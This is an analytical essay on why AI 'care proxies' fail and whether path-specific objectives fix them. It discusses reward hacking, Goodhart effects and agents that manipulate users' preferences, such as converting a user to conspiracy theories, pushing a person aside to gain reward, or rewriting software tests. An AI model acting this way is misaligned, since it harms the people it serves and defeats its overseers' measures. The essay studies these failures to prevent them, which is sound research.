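### Care as a relationship

Nel Noddings, whose *Caring* (1984) helped found the ethics of care, describes caring as a relationship to which both people contribute. The carer pays close attention to the other person's situation and is moved to act on their behalf. The care is complete only when the cared-for person receives it and responds. A baby may respond by relaxing in a parent's arms, or a pupil by becoming absorbed in a project; the response need not be gratitude.

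Rewarding a helper for such responses can reward flattery, as it can when chatbots learn from users' ratings. For Noddings, a response completes care only if the carer's attention came first. A helper that produces the response for its own sake has left out that attention, even if the person can't tell the difference.

Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) defines welfare in terms of care. Something is good for a person if one should want it for her sake insofar as one cares about her. Her welfare can differ from what she wants, since people sometimes sacrifice their own welfare for a cause. It can also differ from her contentment. Someone who cared about the woman with the injured knee would want her to walk again if she could, even if she could be equally content without walking.

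Care proxies reverse Darwall's order of explanation. A designer chooses a measure of how well someone is doing and treats care as whatever raises it. If Darwall is right, nobody can specify welfare completely without already knowing what a caring person would want. Measurement is still useful, and a doctor who cares about a patient will check her blood pressure. But someone who cares about more than the measure needs to correct it.

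Darwall's definition does not resolve every dispute, since two loving parents can want opposite things for the same child. Knowing what is good for someone also does not give a helper permission to bring it about. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall distinguishes caring about a person from respecting her authority to decide for herself. An adult has the authority to refuse to give up smoking even if everyone who cares about her wants her to stop, and this limits what they may do to change her mind. Young children have less of this authority, which is one reason the burning house is a poor model for how an AI system should treat adults.

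### Possible marks of legitimate shaping

If some shaping is legitimate, a designer might look for a feature that identifies it. The obvious candidates are useful evidence, but each sometimes fails.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from guidance that others impose on them. A user authorises guidance when she asks a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her deeper goals. In another version of Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice does this by telling her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier consent cannot settle what the assistant should do, because the question is whether that consent still binds her. Consent is also sensitive to wording, so a helper could obtain it just by choosing how to describe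 the options. *Constructive Alignment* cites a finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent.

**Endorsement afterwards.** Bob approves of the conspiracy theories once he believes them, but his approval results from the change it is supposed to justify. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective based on people's final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence them. Sharma and colleagues required more than approval when they classified chatbot conversations. They did not count a change in someone's values as harm if she had reflected on the chatbot's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that it represented her own values. This standard is better, but Bob might meet it after months of careful thought about misleading evidence. People also tend to value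 an option more after they have chosen it, so some approval would follow almost any choice.

**Openness.** A helper could tell people that it is trying to influence them. Requiring this would rule out the father's promise of carts, which seems too strict, and it may not protect people anyway. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the shifts lasted for 14 days. It also cites an earlier study in which biased writing assistants changed users' attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned the users about the bias. Disclosure still lets people decide whether to use a system, but it doesn't show that a change of mind is legitimate.

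**Appeal to reasons.** A teacher who explains a proof changes a pupil's beliefs by giving grounds that the pupil can check. Changes in values are harder to treat this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes that come from learning or reasoning from genuine changes in value, after which a person's preferences are no more informed or rational than before. A three-year-old whose parents make him share his toys is too young to follow an argument about fairness, and he comes to care about it largely through practice. His parents have shaped him legitimately with very little appeal to reasons. A helper can also mislead an adult by giving good reasons for one side and leaving out those for the other.

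**Freedom to refuse.** Elster suggests that if people are free to act otherwise, necessity has not shaped what they want. The fox doesn't meet this condition, because he could not have had the grapes. A man who gambles on his phone every night does meet it, since he can close the app whenever he likes, but he keeps playing because the app has shaped what he wants. Being free to leave protects people best when they can still judge for themselves whether to leave, like the experienced listener who learned from the results whether a speaker was reliable.

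**No gain to the helper.** A Buddhist teacher's essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle recommends cultivating intentions free of self-interest, and warns that selfish motives can lie behind apparently good ones. This mark is the closest to the shared-cause view, but it is too strict. A piano teacher who charges by the lesson earns more if a pupil comes to love the piano, but that does not make the teaching manipulative. The mark can also be too lenient. The assistant that encouraged Derek to become a poet gained nothing from the resulting change in his preferences, but it left him with a life he disliked. The mark would also be hard for a designer to apply to a helper that learns from reward, because such a helper learns to make only changes that raise its score or accompany something that does.

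Sullberg's account of equanimity is a more moderate version of this last idea. A compassionate system would respond to someone's stress, but its own stability would not depend on relieving that stress, and it would leave people "freer, not more managed". The account describes a good carer well but gives no method for training one.

Combining the marks would exclude many bad cases. A change that someone agreed to, understood, could have stopped and still approves of is much less worrying than Bob's. But the marks are most reliable when nobody is trying to produce them. If a designer rewarded a helper for obtaining consent or later approval, the helper could learn to change people so that they give it, and the mark would become another proxy for care.

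### A narrower shared-cause view

The shared-cause view can avoid the objection by dropping the claim that rewarding changes to the agent is a fault in itself. The narrower claim is that a proxy for care fails because it rewards these changes whether or not someone who cared about the agent would want them for the agent's own sake. Like the original view, this is a reconstruction, and it relies on Darwall's account of welfare.

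One can apply this test by imagining that a change harms the person while everything the score measures stays the same. The father in the parable would not promise the carts if there were a worse fire outside. A helper that scores each step by what Bob wants at the time would keep converting him even if the conversion harmed him, because its score would not fall. The same helper would nudge Diana to exercise. This might do her good, but only by luck, because the helper would still nudge her if the exercise were injuring her without her noticing or the score changing.

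Human carers can fail this check too. A teacher who earns a bonus for exam results has a reason to drop a method that lowers marks, but the bonus gives no reason to drop a method that raises marks and makes pupils hate the subject. Most teachers also care about things the bonus leaves out, which protects the pupils, but a helper that learns only from its score has no such second motive.

The narrower view claims more than that bad rewards are bad, and it could be false. It implies that the harm comes through a change the helper makes to the person, and that the helper makes this change because the score rewards it. If a helper misreads what someone wants and brings her the wrong thing, the mistake that explains the failure comes before any change the helper makes to her, so the case still counts against the view.

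The revision also has drawbacks. Measuring how much a helper has influenced someone is no longer enough to show whether it has failed her, because somebody must also judge whether the influence was good for her. That judgment is fairly easy in Bob's case but much harder in Derek's, since people who cared about him could reasonably disagree about whether to encourage his ambition. Where they disagree, the view doesn't clearly settle whether the helper failed him. The revision also attributes part of the failure to what the score leaves out, rather than to the helper's power over the person, which brings the view closer to its proxy-specific rival.

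## Do separate explanations fit the failures better than a shared one?

The seven main failures of care proxies compared here need more than one explanation, but fewer than seven. Three depend on the helper's power to shape the person it helps, two on its ignorance of what that person wants, and two on a score that measures the wrong things. The shared-cause view explains the first three fairly well. Some rival views are broad enough to cover all seven, but they explain little about why any particular failure happens.

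### Sorting failures by kind

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cares about a goal, sees only a metric, and keeps whatever scores above a threshold. They distinguish four ways in which the metric can stop tracking the goal:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise, so high scores are partly luck.
- Extremal: very high scores lie outside the range where the usual relationship holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
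- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims breaks it. In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Regressional failures are usually the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests using Bayes' rule to correct for the noise. If people's well-being and the noise in their scores are normally distributed with equal variance, someone who scores 4 points above average has an expected well-being only 2 points above average, but choosing the higher score still gives the better expected result.

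*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) instead compares the proxy with the reward the designer wants. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average traffic speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

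Researchers built nine faulty proxies in four simulations and trained agents of increasing size on them. As the agents grew, the true reward fell for five of the proxies: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. In four of the five cases, the fall was sudden. For instance, larger models that controlled a car on a highway entrance ramp learned to stop it there. Average speed rose because nobody on the highway had to slow down, but the car's passengers were stuck.

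In the simulation closest to care, a program gave insulin to a diabetic patient. The program was scored on the patient's health risk, and it failed because the score left out the cost of treatment. The patient needed the program to control their blood sugar, so this failure does not support the shared-cause view.

Both schemes can be applied to the failures of care proxies, with some strain.

| Failure | Variant of Goodhart's law | Type of reward error |
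|---|---|---|
| Unsettled preferences | Causal or adversarial | Ontological |
| Too many options | Extremal | Ontological |
| Harmed bystanders | No clear fit | Scope |
| Rigged goals | Causal or adversarial | No clear fit |
| Misread goals | Regressional or extremal | No clear fit |
| Destroyed payoffs | Causal | Misweighting |
| Influence without benefit | Causal | Ontological |

The separate explanations best fit two of the failures. One is the excess of options, since more options help people up to a point and then overwhelm them. The other is the harm to bystanders, who are in much the same position as the local streets.

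Choosing between "causal" and "adversarial" is harder. Manheim and Garrabrant note that changing grades is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but belongs in another category if the teacher is an agent working under the regulator. A helper could be either regulator or agent, depending on whether one treats it as the designer's tool or as an agent with its own objective. This ambiguity affects the failures that matter most to the shared-cause view.

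Misread goals are a poor fit for Goodhart effects, in which a relationship breaks down under optimisation, because a helper that has misread someone is wrong before it optimises anything. The woman who checks her phone out of habit does resemble one subtype of Goodhart effect, in which the observer ignores an additional cause of the metric. Rigged goals don't fit the scheme of Pan and colleagues, which compares two fixed rewards, because a learner that rigs its goal is choosing which reward it will end up with. "Misweighting" understates the problem with inequity aversion, which gives a better-off agent's payoff a negative weight.

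Researchers also draw the boundaries between the four variants differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal failures as a generalisation of regressional ones and says the two should look similar in its experiments. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the variants to coding agents, lists trivial software tests as extremal and tests written without the usual development effort as causal, but the same tests could easily be both. The labels are useful for describing a failure but often don't identify its cause.

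### Hackable proxies

A more general approach compares a proxy with the true reward without asking why they differ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected total reward. Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

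In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic alone, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner.

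The first proxy is safe only because the robot has so few policies. Suppose it can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.4 but is worth 1.4, so this pair is now hackable too.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can all vary a little in any direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour will raise one reward's sum and lower the other's.

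They found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of the world. A helper could therefore measure a woman's good perfectly and still fail her by misjudging how she would respond to advice.

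Hackability is a weak explanation because nearly all proxies are hackable. In the earlier example, if the woman's original want is the true reward, a score that favours persuading her to want B is hackable by definition, so calling it hackable doesn't explain the cause. The theorem also assumes a reward that depends only on states and actions. Effective empowerment and influence also depend on the probabilities of actions, so the proof does not directly cover them. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Their definition even counts cases where the better policy scores badly. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might give a low score to solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across that solution.

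### What a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omission as one reason a proxy differs from the true reward. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, but the robot's score counts only some of them. More of any feature is better, and limited resources force trade-offs. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score as far as possible.

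They prove that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommender system with four features: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no feature can be negative, the best total is 20, with each feature at 5. A recommender scored on the first two alone would raise each of them to about 7.1 and reduce the others to 0, for a total of about 14.1.

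Another theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. Loosely, moving the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. The first condition often holds because each further increase in what the proxy measures benefits the person less.

On the shared-cause view, the damage comes from the helper's control over the state that the score measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead trace it to control over the features that the score omits. They show that the damage stops if the helper can't affect those features, provided it values the others as the person would. Their model explains why a helper might ruin someone's health to get her what she wants. It doesn't cover an inequity-averse helper that destroys payoffs, because in the model the score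 rises with every feature it counts, whereas such a helper's score can fall when the other agent gains.

Wang and Huang (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* by adapting an economic model of employees whose work is only partly measurable. They assume that quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to evaluation, and its effort is limited. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that evaluation misses.

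The loss can be small, however. Suppose a helper divides its effort between a person's comfort and her skills, but only her comfort is scored. Both matter equally, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the helper gives equal weight to the score and her real priorities, it weights comfort at 1 and skills at 0.5, and spends 80% of its effort on comfort. The total benefit is then only about 5% below the best possible.

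Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it. This resembles what the no-shaping test is meant to detect, because when the person being helped is also the evaluator, an agent can degrade the evaluation by changing her.

### When optimisation does harm

Recent mathematical work tries to separate proxies that merely become less informative from those that do damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They then ask what happens to G as one selects ever higher values of M. If G and ξ are normally distributed and G varies more, its average above a high threshold m is approximately

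m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, raising the threshold by 1 point raises the average goal by about 0.8. The correlation between metric and goal among the top scores still falls towards 0, but they call this case benign because the goal keeps rising.

In another of their examples, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found such a reversal, assuming that the error was independent of the goal and had a thick enough tail, meaning that extreme errors are common enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the error depend on the goal, and in their example a *thinner* tail made the goal fall faster. The way errors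 depend on the goal can therefore matter as much as how large they get.

This somewhat supports the shared-cause view. A helper with power over people could produce large errors exactly where those people are worst off, as the system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories did. But a broken sensor could produce the same pattern, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

Another approach measures harm against ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. It calls the result reward hacking only if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that the change in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

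rE − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E²),

where r is the correlation, E is the gain in the proxy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. With r = 0.8 and E = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement as long as χ² is below about 2.8. At χ² = 5 it allows a loss of 0.4. There is no guarantee at all if the new policy does things that the old one never did. On this account the danger lies in unfamiliar behaviour, and manipulating a person is just one example.

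Capability matters as well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, although a less capable agent can do good with the same objective. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they point out that comparing an outcome with the best possible one doesn't show whether it is harmful or only disappointing. They propose comparing it with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent.

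That baseline changes how some influence rewards should be judged. In the food example, the speaker that is right only 60% of the time is a poor helper, but a trusting listener is still slightly better off with it than without it, so only the speaker that always lies does harm.

### Reading the two tests together

| Failure | If the helper could not shape the person | If the measure were exact | Which view it favours |
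|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled preferences | Disappears | Remains | Shared cause |
| Too many options | Remains | Depends on what the measure was for | Separate causes |
| Harmed bystanders | Remains | Remains | Separate causes |
| Rigged goals | Remains | Disappears | Separate causes |
| Misread goals | Remains | Disappears | Separate causes |
| Destroyed payoffs | Disappears | Remains | Shared cause |
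| Influence without benefit | Disappears, almost by definition | Remains | Shared cause, weakly |

The no-shaping column uses the same restrictions as before. The envious helper can still give, the assistant can still affect bystanders, and the child can still choose which parent to ask.

A defender of the shared-cause view can point out that better measurement clearly fixes only two of the seven failures, both in goal inference. So anyone who thinks of Goodhart's law mainly as noisy measurement will misdiagnose most of the failures. The three failures that depend on shaping also come from three different proxies. Bob's conversion, which is not in the table, adds a case from goal inference, so each of the four proxies has at least one failure that depends on shaping.

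In favor of separate explanations, four of the seven failures remain when the helper can't shape the person. The influence row counts for little because nobody designed that reward to measure care. The other two rows are also less clear than they look, because changing the score would remove the failure without limiting the helper's power. One needs a score based on capacity, and the other needs a score with no envy penalty. These changes have nothing in common except that each corrects a bad score.

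The number of rows that support each view depends on which failures are listed. For example, adding the inequity-averse helper that destroys its own payoff would favor the proxy-specific view. It is more informative to look at which failures group together. Rigged and misread goals both disappear once the helper has the right goal, so they could share an explanation. The harm to bystanders and the excess of options depend more on what the score counts. A few causes, each shared by some of the failures, therefore seem to fit better than a single cause or a separate one for each failure.

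### What a shared cause would have to explain

A useful explanation should rule something out. Hackability rules out very little once an agent has a wide range of policies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes another single explanation, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". It attributes reward hacking to compressing many human values into a simple score, optimising that score strongly, and models and evaluators adapting to each other. This also rules out very little, because every care proxy compresses a person's good into a number, including the ones that work.

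The weak form of the shared-cause view has the same problem. The strong form does better because it can be shown false. It implies that no failure should survive the no-shaping test, and four do, so it is false as a general claim. A defender can limit the claim to failures that involve shaping. That is reasonable if the defender says in advance which failures those are, rather than excluding awkward cases as they come up.

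An explanation should also predict failures in proxies that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a designer rewards a helper for the share of exercises a student completes without asking for help. The shared-cause view predicts that the helper will steer the student towards exercises she can already do. The omission account predicts that the helper will sacrifice something the score leaves out, such as the student's sleep. Either or both predictions could be right. The four variants of Goodhart's law suggest ways the proxy might fail but don't predict which to expect.

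Finally, an explanation should suggest what to change. If shaping is the cause, designers should limit the helper's influence over the student. If omission is the cause, they should protect her sleep or include it in the score. The general theorems support broader advice, such as restricting the available policies or optimising less.

Wang and colleagues classify exploits partly by what the model acts on, including the evaluator and the test environment, which helps identify what is distinctive about care. A coding agent that rewrites a software test has cheated, but changing the test does not itself injure anyone. In a care proxy, the score often depends on the state of the person the helper is supposed to benefit, so tampering with that state can itself injure the person. Unlike the general theorems, the shared-cause view identifies this difference.

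### A prediction that separates the two views

The two explanations predict different results when a helper becomes better at influencing people but no better at anything else. If the failures share a cause, a helper with no such influence should do little harm, and the harm should grow as its influence does. If each proxy fails for its own reason, most of the harm should occur even when the helper has no influence.

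Existing experiments don't settle this. The more capable agents that Pan and colleagues trained had larger networks, longer training, finer control or better information, all of which can improve many abilities at once.

One could test the prediction by simulating the student. Left alone, she chooses hard exercises and completes 40% of them. Tutoring raises this to 70%, or to 75% if it continues past her bedtime. Easy exercises teach her nothing, but she completes 95% of them. The helper can try to steer her towards the easy ones, which works with probability p. If it fails, she does the hard ones without tutoring.

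Steering then scores 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.75 when p is above about 0.64. Below that value, the highest-scoring policy is to tutor her late into the night. Above it, the helper would probably switch to steering, and she would probably stop learning. The experimenter would define in advance what is really good for her, as some combination of learning and sleep, train helpers at values of p from 0 to 1, and compare each result with how she would do with no helper.

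A single simulation would prove little, because the experimenter could get either answer by choosing how much sleep matters. It would be better to draw the numbers at random for hundreds of simulated students, much as Yang and colleagues generated their grid layouts. The experiment should also be repeated with other care proxies, preferably including some whose failures nobody has diagnosed. For each proxy, the harm at p = 0 can then be divided by the harm at p = 1. A ratio close to zero for nearly every proxy would support the shared-cause view, while a large ratio for most of them would mean the failures need separate explanations. Judging by the cases so far, the ratio would probably be large for goal inference and small for effective empowerment.

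## Would one remedy repair all four objectives?

One remedy can stop some kinds of harm in all four care proxies, but it leaves only goal inference useful as an objective. The remedy is to score the helper as if it had no effect on a protected part of the person's state. With goal inference, a designer can protect the person's goals and still reward the helper for achieving them. The other three proxies mostly measure the state that needs protecting, so the remedy removes the reward for helping along with the reward for harm.

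### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* develops this remedy for states it calls *delicate*, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A user's political beliefs are a possible example. A designer may not know which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and may think it wrong to encourage any.

The designer first chooses a default action, such as doing nothing, and estimates how the delicate state would develop after it. Let Z_a be the delicate state that follows the helper's action a, and Z_d the state that follows the default action d. An ordinary objective gives the helper a score of U(a, Z_a). A path-specific objective gives it

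U(a, Z_d).

The rest of the world still responds to the helper's action a, but the score uses the value the delicate state would have had anyway. The action therefore can't affect the score through that state, so the helper has no control incentive on it.

In the paper's example, an agent earns more for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1, and a short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path. An ordinary agent does this and collects the 10. If the person's position is the delicate state, the path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing the person away then doesn't improve the agent's score, so it takes the long path.

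If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent does use the short path. The researchers consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to a change it did not aim for. But the agent would also score nothing for pulling the person out, since that too is an effect on the person's position, whereas an agent that cared about the person would have a reason to do it.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated recommenders. Ten types of user clicked on ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Good recommendations also made them more loyal, so they visited more often. The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, because they thought it fine for a recommender to win loyalty through good service. They tried three versions of the method. One held preferences at their starting values, another simulated how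 preferences would develop under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's favourite topic slowly became more popular with that user. All three slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. The researchers therefore warn that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. A person's beliefs might not be stable. If the content that interests someone most also radicalises them, a recommender can do harm just by being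 accurate.

The method is also hard to use in practice, because designers need to know how the helper's actions affect the person and observe at least part of the delicate state. When the effects unfold over several steps, designers generally cannot determine what the score should be from experiments alone, although they can with a simulation. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the same idea to deception in two simple games by removing the paths that reward an agent for deceiving another.

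### Learning from what a person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a similar remedy for a helper that can rig what it learns about its goal. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, but the agent can write its own. The instruction could instead refer to the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. Writing its own reward would then achieve nothing, because what the agent writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

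To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy and works out, for each way the world might be, which reward the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent then pursues the reward for the world it is in. This makes the learning uninfluenceable, because the agent's real actions can only help it discover which world that is.

In their grid world, an agent asks its parents about a career. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. When each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and averaged 5.0.

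The comparison depends on the choice of default. If the default had been to ask the father, the ordinary agent would have been right. The method does not determine which parent has authority over the child's career, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

For a real person, the natural default is that nobody switched the helper on. This may work well for a helper that books one trip. But after ten years of daily use, we would have to guess what a version of her who never had the helper would want, and that guess would leave out everything she learned with its help.

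### Eight ways to score changing wants

Carroll and colleagues ask more generally whose wants a helper should serve when it can change those wants. They compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the person judges each step.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards changing her wants |
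| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in old wants |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the helper | Gives no credit for helping her wants improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the helper must leave her wants to develop as they would have without it | Often allows only inaction |
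| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard to later steps | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer picks | Requires knowing which version is right |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version of her that could arise | Often allows only inaction |

They class path-specific objectives with natural shifts. This type of score avoids lock-in because it lets the person's wants develop, but only as they would have without the helper. It may still reward harmful influence. For example, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet without the helper, so the helper earns reward by encouraging him until he becomes one, even though he ends up disliking it.

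Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious standard. A policy passes only if every version of the person that could arise would judge it at least as good as the helper doing nothing. The helper then picks a passing policy for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

This works well for the woman who wants A but could be persuaded to want B. Helping her raises her chance of A from 0.4 to 0.6. A version of her who wanted B would lose nothing, because she would not get B either way, so helping passes. Persuasion fails, because it reduces her chance of A to 0. But if the help with A slightly reduced a small chance of getting B, the version who wanted B would object and the helper would have to do nothing. The helper also has to leave Diana alone when she is tired, even though she would later be glad of the nudge to exercise.

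*Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes this standard, so the standard would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. The paper proposes letting systems influence people within limits. One limit is on how strongly a person, at the end, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. Bob would be well within that limit once he believed the conspiracy theories, so the proposal also needs its separate limits on how far preferences may shift. The proposal is a sketch that has not been tested in experiments, and someone would still have to set the limits.

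Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows everything a person might come to want and how the helper's actions would change those wants, so better data about people would not remove the difficulty. Any designer who wants the helper to do more than these cautious rules allow has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Protecting the state that each proxy measures

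Nobody appears to have applied path-specific objectives to all four care proxies, so this analysis is original. It reuses the numbers from the earlier examples. In the example of the woman choosing between doors, the objective protects her preferences but not the doors.

| Proxy and protected state | Helper's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference: what she wants | Wait | 0.4 | 0.4 |
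| Goal inference: what she wants | Help her get A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Goal inference: what she wants | Persuade her to want B | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Effective empowerment: her preferences | Leave her alone | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Effective empowerment: her preferences | Persuade her that all four doors are equally good | 2 | 0.24 |
| Effective empowerment: her preferences | Lock her favourite door | 1.58 | 1.58 |
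| Inequity aversion: the other agent's payoff | Behind: do nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion: the other agent's payoff | Behind: pay 1 to destroy 5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Inequity aversion: the other agent's payoff | Ahead: do nothing | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Inequity aversion: the other agent's payoff | Ahead: give 3 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Influence: the listener's behaviour | Tell a trusting listener the truth | 0.53 | 0 |
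| Influence: the listener's behaviour | Lie to a trusting listener | 0.53 | 0 |

#### Goal inference

The remedy does what a designer would hope for here. Persuasion loses its advantage, and helping her get A becomes the best action.

The drawback is that the helper has no reason to help her reconsider. If it finds out that B would suit her much better, telling her might change her mind, but the score would still be based on her wanting A. The helper would score higher by spending the time getting A for her.

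A designer can reduce the risk of lock-in by resetting the protected want to the person's current one before each decision, so that the helper follows her if she changes her mind on her own. Some risk remains, however. If Bob already believed the conspiracy theories, the helper would keep supplying them, even though he would lose interest if it stopped.

The remedy also does nothing about misread goals. A helper that wrongly thinks she wants to relax will protect the wrong want.

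#### Empowerment

If her preferences are protected, the helper no longer gains by unsettling them, but it still gains by locking her favourite door. The designer could protect the doors as well, but then every action would score 0.24 and the helper would have nothing to learn. Protecting the doors causes the same problem when the helper is scored by capacity. The robot that opened two doors to give someone 1 bit of empowerment would get no credit, because the protection covers which doors are open.

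A narrower remedy can work, such as protecting only a person's access to the pause button in Heitzig and Potham's model. This helps because the button is separate from most of the good the helper can do.

#### Inequity aversion

The helper that is behind no longer destroys anything, because the score still counts the other agent's payoff as 10. But the helper that is ahead stops sharing. Giving away 3 lowers its own payoff to 7 while the other agent's still counts as 4, so sharing scores 5.2 instead of 7.

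The remedy makes matters worse if the penalty for being ahead is strong. With β = 1.2, the helper originally scored highest by giving 3 units to the other agent. Under the path-specific score, it does best by reducing its own payoff to 4, and it has no reason to prefer giving because it scores 4 whether it gives away the 6 units or destroys them.

#### Influence

If the score holds the listener's behaviour fixed, influence is always 0. An agent that also earned rewards in a game would then learn only from the game rewards, like an ordinary learner. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, ordinary learners did worse than agents with an influence reward.

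Protecting only the listener's beliefs would not fix the honesty objective. Truth and lies both work by changing beliefs, so a score that leaves out changes in belief leaves out the effects of both.

### Why a shared cause need not have a shared cure

These results give the shared-cause view some support, because the remedy stops at least one kind of harm in each proxy. But if the strong form of the view were true, the remedy would eliminate all the failures, and several remain. The helper can still lock her favourite door or serve a goal she doesn't have, and an inequity-averse helper can still destroy its own payoff.

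The loss of useful behaviour is harder to interpret. Removing shaping did little good, but that does not rule out shaping as the cause. A surgeon can only cure patients by having the ability to affect them, which also makes it possible to injure them. Similarly, the helper's power over a person can be part of the cause of every failure and still be something that no designer would want to remove.

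The remedy works best for goal inference because its score has two separate parts: the person's wants, which set the standard, and what happens to her, which determines whether the helper has met it. A designer can protect the standard from the helper's influence and still leave the helper free to improve the outcome. The other three proxies don't take a standard of this kind from the person, so there is little to protect except the outcome itself.

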